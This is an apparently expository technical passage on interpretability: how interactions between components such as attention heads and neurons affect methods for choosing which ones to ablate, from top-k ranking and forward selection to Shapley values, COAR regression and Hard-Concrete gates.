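The replacement value affects this part of the interaction. Among the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, s/s′ exceeded 1 for 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

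When heads are ranked by single ablations, self-repair lowers their scores, and *The Hydra Effect* warns that such a ranking doesn't fully reflect how the intact network computes. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit discovery, because a few components matter far more than the rest. Even a large proportional error will often leave those components above the threshold, so mainly the borderline cases change. With a fixed budget, however, the ranking of borderline components decides which ones take the last places in the set. A head with high direct logit attribution but a small ablation effect may have a backup. Ablating it together with later heads whose contributions grow in its absence would test this.

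### A previous-token head and an induction head

The standard example of a chain is a two-head mechanism that continues repeated text. Suppose "Anna Petrov" occurs early in a document and the model later reaches "Anna" again. A previous-token head in an earlier layer has recorded at the position of "Petrov" that "Anna" came before it. An induction head in a later layer uses this record to attend to "Petrov" and raises its probability as the next token. Yan and colleagues cite this mechanism as evidence that studying components one at a time can miss what they do jointly.

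The two heads are complementary in the model because neither can predict "Petrov" in this way without the other. If both are ablated, restoring only one has no effect, while restoring both recovers the prediction. For stopping the behaviour, however, the heads are redundant, because ablating either one is enough. Each has a high single-ablation score, so top-k selects both and uses one of its k places on an ablation that adds nothing.

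Real models are more complicated because they often have several heads of each kind. Ablating one of two previous-token heads may have little effect, and the interactions then combine chain and backup effects. However, Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. If so, their single-ablation scores should be more reliable than those of name movers.

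### Heads that oppose each other

Some components lower the probability of an answer that others raise, but this alone does not create an interaction. Suppose component P adds 1 to the answer's logit and component N independently subtracts 0.7. Ablating P lowers the logit by 1, and ablating N raises it by 0.7. Ablating both lowers it by 0.3, which is the sum of the separate effects.

The result changes if N acts only because P has acted. Rushing and Nanda use the same numbers for this case, which they call erasure: N partly cancels what P wrote. Ablating P then also removes the cancellation, and the logit falls by only 0.3. With f as the fall in the logit,

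f({P}) = 0.3, f({N}) = −0.7, f({P, N}) = 0.3

and Δ = 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.7 = +0.7. For an edit that aims to raise the logit, all the signs flip. Ablating N is worth 0.7 alone but nothing after the ablation of P.

*The Hydra Effect* found this pattern in late MLP layers. These layers often lowered the logit of the model's preferred token, but lowered it less when an attention layer that had promoted the token was ablated. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from this weaker erasure by the MLPs. Some attention heads behave similarly. Rushing and Nanda cite earlier work by McDougall and colleagues on copy-suppression heads, which suppress less when certain earlier heads are absent.

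Within MLP layers, a few neurons can do much of the compensating for an ablated head. In Llama-7B, a single neuron of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases that Rushing and Nanda examined. But the neurons responsible varied across tokens. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens. This variation makes it hard to choose a single set of components for a whole dataset, because Δ for a head and a neuron can be large on some prompts and close to zero on average.

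### Measured interactions

Yan and colleagues calculated Δᵢⱼ for every pair among the 36 heads in layers 6, 8 and 9 of GPT-2 small, using sentences that test for gender stereotypes about occupations. They also mapped interactions among the model's twelve MLP layers. In some pairs the joint edit raised the metric by more than the sum of the separate effects, and in others by less. They conclude that linear approximations don't hold in general, contrary to the findings of several earlier papers, including *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. But they mapped only three of the twelve attention layers, so we can't infer from this result how common large interactions are among all heads.

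Some of the interaction may also come from the metric. Yan and colleagues measure the relative change in a ratio of two probabilities. If one edit multiplies this ratio by 1.5 and another by 1.4, and neither affects how the other works, the pair multiplies it by 2.1. The separate effects are then 0.5 and 0.4 and the joint effect is 1.1, so Δ = 0.2. If they measured the change in the logarithm of the ratio instead, Δ would be zero.

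Multiplicative interactions between edits hardly matter for the heads, because the largest separate effect in that model and dataset was 0.105, and the product of two such effects is about 0.01. They may matter for MLP components, whose joint effects can be far larger. They don't harm the ranking on a single prompt, since the k edits with the largest factors also have the largest product.

Testing every pair is feasible for attention heads in a small model but not for neurons. At the rate Yan and colleagues tested single neurons, testing the 42 million pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small would take about a year and a half.

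There is evidence from document search that high-ranking heads duplicate each other. *RE³RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) used attention heads of Qwen3-4B to rank 50 retrieved passages by relevance to a question. Each head ranked the passages by the attention it gave them. The best head placed 55.1% of the relevant passages in its top three. The researchers divided the other 1,151 heads into four groups by accuracy. In each group, the median head found between 8.1% and 9.2% of the relevant passages that the best head missed. An equally accurate head with independent errors would have found about 55% of them, and a random order found 6.2%.

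Combining heads added little. Alone, the two heads with the highest selection scores placed an average of 59.4% and 59.2% of each question's relevant passages in the top three. Adding their attention together raised this only to 60.0%. A random order would reach 6%, so each head improves on chance by about 53 points and the pair by about 54. The interaction, which is the pair's gain minus the sum of the separate gains, is about −53 points. The score's 100% limit accounts for only about 13 of those points. The top 64 heads together did 4.4 points worse than the top two. The experiment shows that heads with high separate scores can carry almost the same information, but it doesn't show what ablating them would do, because it combined heads to rank passages and didn't edit the model.

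### Recovering interactions from random sets

Testing pairs takes much more computation as N grows, and it misses interactions that appear only among three or more components. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) offers an alternative for models in which only a few interactions are large. It switches many components on and off at once, records the output, and works out which interactions would explain the results. The components in the paper are parts of the input, such as words, but the mathematics also applies to attention heads.

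The method uses the Fourier transform of the set function, which expresses the output as a weighted sum with one term for each subset of components. The coefficient for a pair is a quarter of the pair's interaction averaged over all on-off settings of the other components. This average can capture interactions that Δᵢⱼ in the unedited model does not. For a head with two backups, every Δᵢⱼ is zero in the unedited model, but two of the three heads interact when the third is off, so the average isn't zero.

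SPEX chooses the on-off patterns so that an algorithm from error-correcting codes can identify the large coefficients. It handled inputs with about 1,000 parts and predicted model outputs up to 20% better than methods that ignore interactions. Its weakness is that it needs many runs, about 20,000 for 100 parts and interactions among up to five of them.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this roughly tenfold. They noticed that a large interaction among several words usually comes with large interactions among subsets of those words. Decision trees are good at learning such nested patterns. The procedure is:

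1. Run the model with random subsets of components switched off.
2. Train a collection of decision trees to predict the output from the subset.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest, typically about 200.
4. Find the best set of a given size under this simplified function with an integer-programming solver.

The ProxySPEX paper then applies its method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, measuring accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history. For three groups of three layers, at the start, middle and end of the network, it searches for the heads to keep and sets the others to zero. At each of three set sizes, the sets from ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy on test questions than both the sets from a linear regression with one coefficient per head and the best of 5,000 random sets. The regression also used results from random subsets, so its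 lower accuracy can't come from scoring heads only in the intact model, but it has no terms for interactions between heads.

Interactions, especially those within a layer, accounted for a larger share of the variation in the deeper layers. Heads in the same layer can't pass information to each other, so these interactions must arise later, but few layers remain near the end of the network. The metric may be partly responsible, because accuracy changes only when one answer's logit overtakes another's. If two heads each contribute 0.6 to the correct answer's lead and the lead is 1, ablating either one leaves the answer correct but ablating both makes it wrong, even though their effects on the logits simply add. Repeating the experiment with logit differences would separate this effect of the metric from interactions in later layers.

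### A cheap test of additivity

Anyone who has chosen a set by separate scores can check at little cost whether the effects add up. Let

G(S) = f(S) − Σ f({i}) over all i in S

This gap is the sum of all interactions within S, from pairs upwards. If the separate scores come from actual edits, calculating G for the chosen set takes one more run over the dataset. If they come from gradients or probes, measuring the separate effects takes k more runs.

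One then does the same for a few dozen random sets of size k, and compares the predicted sums with the measured effects. A suitable summary is the R² that Kang and colleagues use to test their own predictions:

R² = 1 − Σ (measured − predicted)² / Σ (measured − mean measured)²

For GPT-2 small with 50 random sets, the whole test takes 195 runs, of which 144 are the single-head tests.

Top-k selects the strongest components, which often belong to the same mechanism, so the chosen set can have a large gap even if random sets are almost additive. In the four-head example, the gap is −4.6 for heads A and B but zero for four of the six possible pairs.

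A negative gap in the chosen set can also come from noise. Selecting the components with the highest noisy scores favours those whose scores happen to be too high, so the sum of their scores is too high as well. Measuring both the separate effects and the effect of the whole set on prompts not used for selection removes this bias.

A large gap between predicted and measured effects is a reason to try a method that evaluates components together, but it doesn't prove the ranking is bad. If every set had exactly half its predicted effect, the gaps would be large, but top-k would still find the best set. It is therefore worth checking whether sets with higher predicted sums also have higher measured effects, as well as checking R².

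A small gap between the predicted and measured values also does not prove that the ranking is optimal. Suppose the interaction between A and B were zero instead of −4.6. Top-2 selection would choose A and B, and their measured value would match the predicted 9.8, but C and D would still be worth 10. Testing the chosen set covers only the interactions inside it, while another set may be better because of interactions among components that the ranking left out. Even inside the chosen set, positive and negative interactions can cancel and leave no gap.

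Testing random sets of components can easily miss an interaction between two particular components. A random set of ten attention heads in GPT-2 small has a 0.44% chance of containing both members of a particular pair, so 50 such sets have only about a one in five chance of including that pair at least once.

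## Stepwise selection, averaged scores and exact search

Separate scoring measures every component against the same background, usually the unedited network. A method can take other components into account without optimising all selection variables at once. Stepwise selection builds the set step by step and measures each candidate together with the components already chosen. Averaged scoring keeps one score per component but averages its effect over many settings of the others. Researchers have also replaced the ranking step with an exact solver, which helps only if the function it maximises includes interactions between components.

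### Forward, backward and swap moves

Forward selection is the stepwise greedy procedure described earlier. If S is the set so far, adding component j gains

f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) = f({j}) + Σ Δᵢⱼ over all i in S + higher-order interactions within S ∪ {j} that involve j

This includes the interactions between j and the components already in S, but not those between j and components that the search might add later. In the four-head example, forward selection picks A first, which gives a score of 5. Adding B would then increase the score by only 0.2, while adding C or D would increase it by 2, so the search ends with A and C and a score of 7. This is higher than the 5.2 from top-2 selection but lower than the 10 from C and D. The search can measure the +6 interaction between C and D only after it has selected one of them, and by then it has already selected the two components it is allowed.

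Backward selection starts with every component edited and repeatedly restores the one whose restoration lowers the score least. Each measurement therefore includes a component's interactions with everything still in the set. The four heads together have a score of 15.2. Restoring B lowers it by 0.2. Restoring A then lowers it by 5, whereas restoring C or D would lower it by 8. This leaves C and D, the best pair.

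Backward selection makes different mistakes. Suppose heads X and Y are independent and worth 3 each, and a third head, worth 5, does most of what X and Y do and nothing else. Restoring the third head while X and Y stay edited loses nothing, so the search discards it first. With a budget of one head, it ends up with a head worth 3 instead of 5. Another problem is that the first measurements come from a network with every candidate edited, and a language model with all its heads ablated may behave so differently that these measurements are weak evidence about the behaviour of interest.

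A swap move exchanges one selected component for one outside the set and keeps the exchange if f rises. If the selected set is A and C, exchanging A for D raises f from 7 to 10. Swaps can correct early mistakes, but the search stops too soon if any further improvement requires exchanging two components at once.

All these moves take many more evaluations than a ranking. The last column below is for GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, and a budget of 40%.

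| Procedure | Sets to evaluate | 154 of 384 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k by single edits | N | 384 |
| Forward selection | k(2N − k + 1)/2 | 47,355 |
| Backward selection | [N(N + 1) − k(k + 1)]/2 | 61,985 |
| One full round of swaps | k(N − k) | 35,420 |

Forward selection needs close to Nk evaluations to choose k of N components when k is small relative to N. Choosing 5% of the 36,864 hidden neurons in GPT-2 small would take about 66 million evaluations, each requiring a run over the whole dataset.

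### How close forward selection gets to the best set

There is a guarantee for forward selection, but it requires two properties of f. The function must be monotone, so that adding a component never lowers it, and submodular, so that a component's gain never increases as the set grows:

f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {j}) − f(T) whenever S is contained in T and j is outside T

If all interactions are pairwise, f is submodular exactly when no Δᵢⱼ is positive. Redundancy is allowed and complementarity is not.

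Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that forward selection then reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible value. Let O be the best set of k components and G the current set. Since f is monotone, adding all of O to G would bring the value to at least f(O). Since f is submodular, the separate gains of O's members, measured at G, add up to at least the remaining gap f(O) − f(G). There are at most k of these gains, so one of them is at least a k-th of the gap, and forward selection always adds a component at least that good. Each step therefore leaves at most a share 1 − 1/k of the gap, and after k steps

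f(G) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ] · f(O) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · f(O)

Top-k has no comparable guarantee, even under these conditions. Suppose ten heads are copies of each other, so that any number of them together is worth 1, and ten other heads are independent and worth 0.9 each. With a budget of ten, top-k selects the ten copies, for a total of 1, while forward selection takes one copy and nine independent heads, for a total of 9.1.

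The step of the proof that adds up the separate gains fails when heads are complementary. At the start of the four-head example, the gap to C and D is 10, but their separate gains add up to only 4. For a budget of two, the formula would guarantee 75% of the best value, but forward selection gets 70%. The result can be far worse when two heads are complete backups for each other. Even if ablating both is worth 10, forward selection instead picks any two heads that have small effects of their own.

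Das and Kempe (2011) extended the guarantee to functions that are only approximately submodular. Their submodularity ratio γ is the largest number for which

Σ [f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S)] over all j in B ≥ γ · [f(S ∪ B) − f(S)]

holds for all the sets S and B that the proof needs. The left side adds up the gains of B's members one at a time, and the right side contains their joint gain. If f is monotone, forward selection reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value. This is 63% at γ = 1 and 39% at γ = 0.5. The four-head example has γ = 0.4, which guarantees only 33%, less than half of what the search achieves there.

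Real networks may not meet even the weaker conditions. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested these conditions on attention heads of the language model Pythia-410M in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They used pools of eight heads, small enough to evaluate all 256 subsets. Adding a head lowered the score in 17% to 31% of cases, depending on the type of prompt. The smallest ratios lay between −5.8 and −2.6, and the theorem gives no guarantee when the ratio is negative.

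In these pools, forward selection's sets still scored at most 0.043 below the best subset, on a scale where 1 is perfect. So a failed guarantee is a poor reason to reject the method, although eight heads are too few to show how it performs on hundreds.

### Two searches over attention heads

In Li and colleagues' main experiment, a prompt contains 200 letters, each B or C, followed by 50 copies of A and a request to choose between the words "various" and "successful". Neither word is correct. The model's preference, measured as the difference between the two words' logits, changes when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150, and the task is to find the heads responsible for this change.

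The search scores a set of heads by averaging two quantities, removal and recovery. Removal is the share of the change that disappears when the heads' outputs at the last token are set to zero. Recovery is how closely the change reappears when those outputs are replaced by their averages from prompts with the other count.

The researchers kept 192 of the 384 heads by direct logit attribution, reduced these to 48 by testing each one alone, and then ran forward selection up to twelve heads. This takes 702 set evaluations, compared with 4,542 for forward selection over all the heads. However, both filters score each head separately, so a head that matters only in combination with others can be removed before forward selection begins.

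The table gives the removal score as the set grows, for four ways of ordering the same letters.

| Order of letters | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 8 heads | 12 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.906 | 0.908 | 0.910 | 0.911 | 0.918 | 0.920 |
| Alternating | 0.465 | 0.781 | 0.916 | 0.919 | 0.927 | 0.931 |
| Random | 0.254 | 0.448 | 0.612 | 0.745 | 0.875 | 0.892 |
| Cs first | 0.142 | 0.285 | 0.371 | 0.463 | 0.598 | 0.655 |

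With the Bs first, one head accounts for nearly all of the change, and eleven more add almost nothing. With the Cs first, twelve heads are still not enough to reach the target of 0.85. The whole change is also much smaller with the Bs first (0.24 logits) than with the Cs first (1.97), so the single head removes about 0.22 logits and the twelve heads remove about 1.29. Curves like these are a practical way to choose k, and forward selection produces them without extra computation because each step gives a complete set for its size.

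They can also reveal complementarity. If f is submodular, each step of forward selection gains no more than the step before it, so a clear rise in the gains would show that some components work better together. With the Cs first, the third head raised the combined score by 0.089 and the fourth by 0.103, but the model ran at 16-bit precision, and rounding could explain a difference this small.

How much the joint search helped is unclear. In a rerun at higher precision, with eight heads, forward selection's combined score was 0.006 to 0.039 higher than that of a ranking by direct logit attribution. In the original run with the Cs first and twelve heads, the ranking removed more of the change (0.704 against 0.655) but recovered less of it (0.648 against 0.759). The two methods also select heads by different criteria, because direct logit attribution measures neither removal nor recovery. Li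 and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare forward selection with a top-k ranking by the same score from the same pool. That comparison would show what the interactions contribute.

*Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (Tian, Mo and colleagues, 2026) combines forward selection with swaps. As in RE³RANK, the task is to rank documents for a search query by the attention that selected heads give them. The paper measures ranking quality by nDCG@10, a score out of 100 that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten.

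They first keep the 64 heads that rank documents best on their own. For each training query, forward selection then adds up to eight of these heads, stopping early if no addition helps. Selected heads are then swapped for unselected ones until no swap improves the result. This takes at most 484 evaluations per query, plus at most 448 for each round of swaps. The evaluations take little compute because the model doesn't change. One forward pass gives the attention weights of all heads, and testing a set only requires adding up the weights of the heads in it.

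The search can't run on new queries because it only works when the relevant documents are already known. So the researchers trained a small network, called a router, to predict from the query which heads the search would select. They compared it with QRhead and CoRehead, two methods that score each head separately and use the same top-ranked heads for every query. The table gives average nDCG@10 on two collections of search tasks, and includes only the better of QRhead and CoRehead in each case.

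| Model | BEIR, top-ranked heads | BEIR, router | BRIGHT, top-ranked heads | BRIGHT, router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42.5 | 43.0 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.6 | 49.6 | 18.6 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0 | 50.5 | 19.5 | 19.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44.2 | 44.9 | 15.9 | 16.5 |

The router scores higher than the rankings in every comparison, by 0.3 to 1.0 points. But it differs from them both in learning from jointly selected sets and in choosing different heads for different queries. Tian and colleagues report no test of a single jointly selected set for all queries, so the gain may come entirely from adapting to the query. The early stop also makes complementary heads harder to find. If two heads help only as a pair, neither improves the result when added alone, and swaps can't help because they never enlarge the set.

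### Shapley values

An averaged score takes account of a component's partners without building a set. The best-known example comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide the winnings of a group among its members. Suppose someone edits all N components one after another in a random order and records how much f changes when it is component i's turn. The Shapley value of i is the average of this change over all possible orders:

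φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)] over all sets S that exclude i

The values of all components add up to the effect of editing everything. In half of the orders i comes after j, and its change then includes their interaction. If there are only pairwise interactions, this gives

φᵢ = f({i}) + ½ Σⱼ Δᵢⱼ

Each member of a pair therefore gets half of their interaction. In the four-head example, A gets 5 − 2.3 = 2.7, B gets 4.8 − 2.3 = 2.5, and C and D get 2 + 3 = 5 each. C and D now have the highest values, and they are the best pair, which forward selection missed. Three-way interactions are also split equally, so a head and its two backups each get a third of their joint effect.

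The weakness of ranking by Shapley value is that a component's score includes its share of an interaction whether or not the other component is selected. Suppose heads P and Q are interchangeable and worth 6, alone or together, while an independent head R is worth 2.5. The interaction between P and Q is −6, so the Shapley values are 3 for P, 3 for Q and 2.5 for R. With a budget of two, the ranking selects P and Q, worth 6. Forward selection takes P and then R, because Q would add nothing to P. This gives a total of 8.5, the best possible.

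No other averaging rule fully solves this problem. P and Q behave identically, so any rule that treats identical heads alike gives them equal scores. Ranking both above R leads to the wrong choice for a budget of two, and ranking both below R leads to the wrong choice for a budget of one, because R alone is worth 2.5 while either P or Q alone is worth 6.

Exact Shapley values require evaluating f on all 2ᴺ sets, but sampling random orders of the components gives an estimate. Each order takes N evaluations and yields one measurement for every component, so 100 orders over 384 heads take 38,400 evaluations, somewhat fewer than forward selection of 154 heads. The average also gives equal weight to every set size, which is more awkward than the number of evaluations. For someone who wants to ablate ten heads, much of the score describes the effect of ablating one more head when hundreds are already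 gone.

### Regression on random ablations

COAR, short for component attribution via regression, averages over sets of a fixed size. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, developed it mainly for image classifiers. For one input, the procedure is:

1. Ablate a random share α of the components and record the model's output.
2. Repeat this many thousands of times with new random sets.
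3. Fit the output by least squares as a constant plus a weight wᵢ for each component that was left intact.

The output is the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. The weight wᵢ estimates how far the margin falls when component i is ablated.

A short calculation shows how much of the interactions these weights include. Let f be the fall in the margin, assume only pairwise interactions, and suppose that each component is ablated independently with probability α. The best linear fit then has

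wᵢ = f({i}) + α Σⱼ Δᵢⱼ

Shah and colleagues ablate exactly a share α of the components each time, which gives almost the same ranking in a large network. As α approaches zero, the weights become the single-ablation effects, and at α = ½ they equal the Shapley values for this kind of function. The experiments set α to 5% or 10%. At 5%, the weights in the four-head example would be 4.77 for A, 4.57 for B and 2.3 each for C and D, so the ranking would still select A and B. C and D overtake A only when α exceeds 0.28. In a large network, even a small α can matter because each component is ablated along with many others. For example, ablating 5% of the 22,720 convolutional filters in ResNet-50, an image classifier, removes 1,136 filters.

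The fitted weights predict the effects of new random sets much better than single ablations do. In ResNet-50, with 5% of filters ablated, the average correlation between predicted and actual margins was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for sums of single-ablation effects. A correlation of 0.65 accounts for only about 42% of the variation between sets. The rest comes from interactions that no sum can represent and from error in the fitted weights. In the smaller ResNet-18, weights fitted with 10% of filters ablated gave a correlation of 0.74 when 10% were ablated and 0.68 when 15% were ablated.

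Shah and colleagues suggest that this decline reflects the limits of a linear model and propose decision trees as an alternative. ProxySPEX later used decision trees for attention heads.

COAR needs 50,000 runs for the 2,306 filters of ResNet-18 and 100,000 for ResNet-50. The researchers report that the weights are only slightly less accurate with two to five times fewer runs.

To edit a model, they calculate the weights for a few target examples, whose predictions should change, and for some reference examples, whose predictions should not. Each component then receives the statistic of an ordinary t-test:

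τᵢ = (mean wᵢ on targets − mean wᵢ on references) / standard error of the difference

Ablating the k components with the most negative values should improve the targets, and ablating those with the most positive values should make the targets worse. Adding reference examples is useful because a filter that matters equally for all images then gets a value near zero, but the final step is still a top-k ranking.

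| Aim of the edit | Components ablated | Target accuracy before | Target accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66% | 20% |
| Improve the worst group in Waterbirds | 210 of 22,720 | 64% | 83% |
| Improve the worst group in CelebA | 26 of 22,720 | 47% | 85% |
| Disable a planted trigger | 25 (about 1%) | 37% | 84% |
| Ignore misleading text in images | 300 of 82,944 | 51% | 89% |

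Waterbirds and CelebA are image datasets in which models learn misleading associations, such as one between a bird's type and the background. The planted trigger was a blue square that the researchers added to half of the aeroplane images in a ResNet-18's training data. The last edit concerns CLIP, which matches images with text and can mistake a household object for a taxi if the word "taxi" is written on the picture. Accuracy on other images hardly changed, except in CelebA, where overall test accuracy fell by 5%.

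The same method can correct individual mistakes. Ablating three filters changed one prediction from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". Making a separate edit for each misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set corrected every one, with a median drop in accuracy of 0.2%.

These results show that removing a small set of components can change a model precisely. They are weaker evidence that averaging over interactions helps choose those components, because none of the five main experiments repeats the edit with components ranked by single ablation. In ResNet-50, the weights also describe filters' effects in a network that has lost 1,136 filters, while the edits remove between 3 and 210. For edits that small, single-ablation effects might work as well or better, even though they predict the effects of large ablations poorly.

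### Exact search over added scores

Forward selection can go wrong because it never revisits a choice. An alternative is to look for an exact solution. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried this for circuits made of edges, the connections between components. They scored every edge with a gradient method and compared two ways of turning the scores into a circuit.

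The usual way starts at the output and works backwards, adding the top-ranked edges that lead into components already in the circuit. The paper calls this greedy, but the scores stay fixed throughout, so it is not stepwise selection in the sense used here. The alternative is an integer linear program. With a(e) for the score of edge e and xₑ equal to 1 if the circuit includes it, the program is

maximise Σ a(e) · xₑ, subject to Σ xₑ ≤ k and xₑ ∈ {0, 1}

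The circuit must also contain the input and the output, and every other component in it must have at least one incoming and one outgoing edge. A solver can find the exact optimum, but this becomes slow for large models.

The program achieved clearly higher total scores than the greedy method, but its circuits were hardly more faithful. The table gives the distance between circuit and model, which is the area between the faithfulness curve and its ideal value of 1 over a range of circuit sizes. Lower is better. In this comparison, the program also had to include a minimum share of edges with positive scores.

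| Task | Model | Greedy | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a name | GPT-2 small | 0.0308 | 0.0294 |
| Completing a name | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.0374 | 0.0370 |
| Completing a name | Gemma-2 2B | 0.0658 | 0.0760 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.1846 | 0.1820 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma-2 2B | 0.0880 | 0.0907 |
| Science questions | Gemma-2 2B | 0.0458 | 0.0451 |

The largest improvement is about 5%, and the largest deterioration is about 16%. On the validation data, the program without the rule about positive edges did better than the greedy method in three of the six cases and worse in the other three.

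Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the edge scores don't match the edges' true importance. That is plausible for gradient estimates, but even perfectly accurate separate scores would miss interactions between edges, because the program only maximises their sum. If two edges carry the same information, the program counts both in full, and solving it exactly doesn't correct this. The connectivity constraints capture one kind of dependence, since an edge from a component that receives no input is useless, but they don't measure how much two connected edges add to each other's effect. For a set of heads without such constraints, a solver can't improve on ranking, which already maximises the sum.

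Other results in the same study suggest that the choice of objective matters more than how well it is optimised. On the GPT-2 validation data, the integer program alone reduced the distance from 0.0411 to 0.0370. Keeping the greedy method but reserving a share of the circuit for edges with positive scores reduced it to 0.0221. The researchers chose the share on the same data, so this gain is probably somewhat overestimated.

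An exact solver is useful when the objective includes interaction terms, as in ProxySPEX. In the four-head example, a solver given the pairwise interactions would choose heads C and D. But measuring every pair of heads in GPT-2 medium takes 73,536 evaluations, which is more than forward selection takes to choose 154 heads.

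## Joint optimisation of component weights

Joint optimisation accounts for interactions between components without measuring every pair separately. It partially edits all components at once and adjusts these edits together by gradient descent.

### The common recipe

Most of these methods follow the same steps:

1. Freeze the model's own weights.
2. Give every component i a selection variable mᵢ between 0 and 1, and choose a starting value.
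3. Run the model on some examples with all the partial edits active, so that component i outputs (1 − mᵢ)·aᵢ + mᵢ·eᵢ.
4. Calculate the objective, which is the metric minus a penalty for editing many components.
5. Run one backward pass to get the derivative of the objective with respect to every mᵢ, and move each mᵢ a small step in the direction that improves the objective.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times, then round each mᵢ to 0 or 1.

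As with gradient scores, the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of components, N. For attention heads, Yan and colleagues go through the dataset 15 times, whereas ranking the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL by single edits takes 1,200 passes. However, the backward pass needs more memory because it requires storing the activations from the forward pass.

Interactions enter at two points. In step 3, aᵢ is the output that component i computes from a stream that the earlier edits have already changed. In step 5, the derivative for mᵢ holds at the current values of all the other variables. If interactions are only pairwise and the effect is linear in each variable, then

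F(m) − F(0) = Σᵢ sᵢ·mᵢ + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Δᵢⱼ·mᵢ·mⱼ

∂F/∂mᵢ = sᵢ + Σⱼ Δᵢⱼ·mⱼ

where sᵢ = f({i}) is the separate effect. In the four-head example, the gradient changes as follows:

| Current state | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 5 | 4.8 | 2 | 2 |
| All at 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| A and B at 1, others at 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| A and C at 1, others at 0 | 5 | 0.2 | 2 | 8 |
| C and D at 1, others at 0 | 5 | 4.8 | 8 | 8 |
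| All at 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 8 | 8 |

When all variables are 0, the gradient equals the separate scores and favours A and B. When they are all 0.5, it equals the Shapley values and favours C and D. In a real network, the gradient at 0.5 can differ from the Shapley values, because halving every head's output is not the same as averaging over random sets of fully edited heads.

Allowing intermediate values doesn't change the best solution in this example. When F is linear in each variable, moving a variable to the better end of its range can't lower F, so some set of full edits is at least as good as every partial one. Networks are not linear in this way, so a half-edited head can have a larger effect than an untouched or fully edited one.

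### A fixed price per component

The simplest penalty subtracts a constant c for each edited component, so the search maximises F(m) − c·Σmᵢ. In the example, the best sets of one, two, three and four heads have F values of 5 (A), 10 (C and D), 15 (A, C and D) and 15.2 (all four). Editing A, C and D is best for any c between 0.2 and 5. Below 0.2, editing all four is best, and above 5, editing none is best. At exactly 5, the best sets of one, two and three heads tie with editing nothing, each with a penalised score of zero.

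No fixed penalty per head therefore singles out C and D, although they are the best pair by a wide margin. A fixed penalty can single out the best set of size k only if the curve of best value against set size bends downwards at k, and here the curve is a straight line from zero to three heads.

Constraining the set's size to two solves this problem, since C and D are by definition the best set of two. Penalising the distance from the target size also works. If the objective subtracts μ·(|S| − 2)² instead of a penalty on each component, C and D become the best set of any size once μ exceeds 5.

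But gradient steps may not reach the optimum. With a penalty of 3 per component, the best set is A, C and D, which scores 15 − 9 = 6. If all variables start at 0, the gradients after subtracting the penalty are 2 for A, 1.8 for B, and −1 for C and D. C and D stay at 0. A and B both rise at first, but each lowers the other's gradient. Because A is slightly ahead, it keeps rising while B falls back to 0, leaving A alone with a score of 2. If all variables start at 0.5, the net gradients are −0.3, −0.5, 2 and 2. C and D rise to 1, B falls to 0, and A recovers once B has fallen, so the search reaches the best set.

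### Hard-Concrete gates

Penalising the number of edited components gives no useful gradient, because the count doesn't change when a variable moves from 0.3 to 0.4. Penalising the sum of the variables' values (an L1 penalty) does give a gradient, but it also shrinks the values that should stay large.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, made the gates random and penalised the expected count. Their gate g is 1 when a part stays and 0 when it goes. Each gate has one learned number, log α, and its value in a given run comes from a random draw u between 0 and 1:

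s = sigmoid[(log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β]

g = min(1, max(0, 1.2·s − 0.1))

The second line stretches s from the interval (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1), then sets values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1. The temperature β controls how often the gate takes a value in between. With β = 0.5 and log α = 0, the gate is fully closed in 23% of runs, fully open in 23%, and partly open in the rest. With log α = 2, it is closed in 4% and fully open in 69%.

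The probability that a gate isn't closed has a simple formula, which is smooth in log α:

P(g > 0) = sigmoid(log α + 2.4β)

The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of open gates, and the loss adds it at a price of λ per gate:

loss = task loss + λ · Σ P(gᵢ > 0)

After training, one removes the noise and uses g = min(1, max(0, 1.2·sigmoid(log α) − 0.1)), which is exactly 0 when log α is below about −2.4.

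Louizos and colleagues developed the gates for individual weights and neurons, to make networks smaller during training. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) applied the gates to whole attention heads in a translation model. Nearly all their gates ended almost fully open or almost fully closed, although the penalty doesn't reward open gates. They attribute this to the noise, which makes intermediate values unreliable. One model with only 10 of its 48 encoder heads scored within 0.15 BLEU of the full model.

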